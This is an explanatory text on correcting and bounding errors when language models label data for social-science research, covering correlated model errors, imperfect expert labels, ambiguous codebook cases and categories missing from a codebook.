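A researcher can sometimes estimate error rates without any expert labels. Dell and Rambachan describe a result from the 1970s that applies to yes/no labels from at least three annotators. Each annotator must be more likely to label a true positive "yes" than a true negative, and the annotators' errors must be independent among items with the same true label. The researcher can then use the pattern of agreement to calculate the share of items that are truly positive and each annotator's error rates.

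Language models often make the same mistakes, so the second condition usually fails. Suppose that 250 of 500 protests are obvious, and that three models each find 80% of these, independently of one another, but none of the other 250. The labels would look the same if there were only 250 protests, so the method would estimate each model's recall at 80%, although the true figure is 40%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) propose a weaker assumption, which Dell and Rambachan summarise. A researcher uses other datasets with known answers to estimate how strongly the models' errors are correlated, then reports a range of results that allows for that correlation. The range is reliable only if the models behave similarly on the new data.

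### When the experts may be wrong

The corrections treat expert labels as the truth. If the experts in the protest example found only 80% of the protests and made no false positives, the corrected estimate would be about 4% instead of 5%. More expert labels of the same kind would narrow the interval around 4%. Dell and Rambachan acknowledge that nothing can correct arbitrary errors in a model's labels if the expert labels also contain arbitrary errors. They recommend a small expert sample of the highest possible quality, labeled under close supervision using a carefully defined rule.

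Nakamura and colleagues object in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that when the codebook allows more than one reading of a text, choosing one expert's answer hides the ambiguity.

One proposal is to calculate the result twice, counting the ambiguous texts first one way and then the other. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 articles clearly report protests and another 30 describe rallies that the codebook neither includes nor excludes. The share of articles that report protests then lies between 4% and 7%.

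People don't need to read every text to find the ambiguous ones. Several models label the whole collection, and strong disagreement between them marks a text as probably ambiguous (Â = 1). People then judge a random sample (S = 1) and record whether each text really is ambiguous (A). The corrected value has the same form as in design-based supervised learning:

Ã = Â + (S / chance of selection) × (A − Â)

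Nakamura and colleagues tried this on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. An earlier study had asked which countries present climate change as a security issue. The three researchers reviewed 200 random passages with a new codebook and classified 24 as ambiguous. One borderline passage called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not suggest that the Security Council should deal with it.

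In a regression, the lower bound counts each ambiguous passage as whichever answer, "yes" or "no", lowers the coefficient, and the upper bound uses whichever answer raises it. The resulting range was wide enough to include both positive and negative effects. Design-based supervised learning and regression on the uncorrected model labels both gave much narrower intervals, because both approaches assume that every passage has one correct label.

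The bounds are deliberately pessimistic. The lowest coefficient for the Security Council's permanent members generally requires coding an ambiguous passage as "no" if a permanent member said it and "yes" if any other country did, which no consistent codebook would do. A researcher could get a more realistic range by writing two or three defensible rules for the ambiguous cases and running the regression under each.

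### Categories nobody looked for

None of these methods can correct for a category that isn't in the codebook. Suppose a codebook for protest coverage lists marches, strikes and sit-ins but not consumer boycotts. The model and the experts both label boycotts "other", so their labels agree and the methods have nothing to correct. The estimated share of "other" may be exactly right, but the methods can't estimate the share of boycotts.

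Dell and Rambachan call the search for things worth measuring "discovery", and distinguish it from "observation", which applies an existing definition to many items. As an example of discovery, they describe a study in which Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) predicted from defendants' mug shots whether judges would detain them before trial. Recorded characteristics and known facial features left much of the prediction's accuracy unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan identified two new features, which they called "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and confirmed on separate data that both helped predict the decisions.

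Even a perfect correction of the existing labels would not have revealed either feature. To look for missing categories in text, a researcher might read items labelled "other", or items with no label, without using a fixed list of answers. Any new category then needs its own definition and its own random sample of expert labels before these formulas can estimate how common it is.
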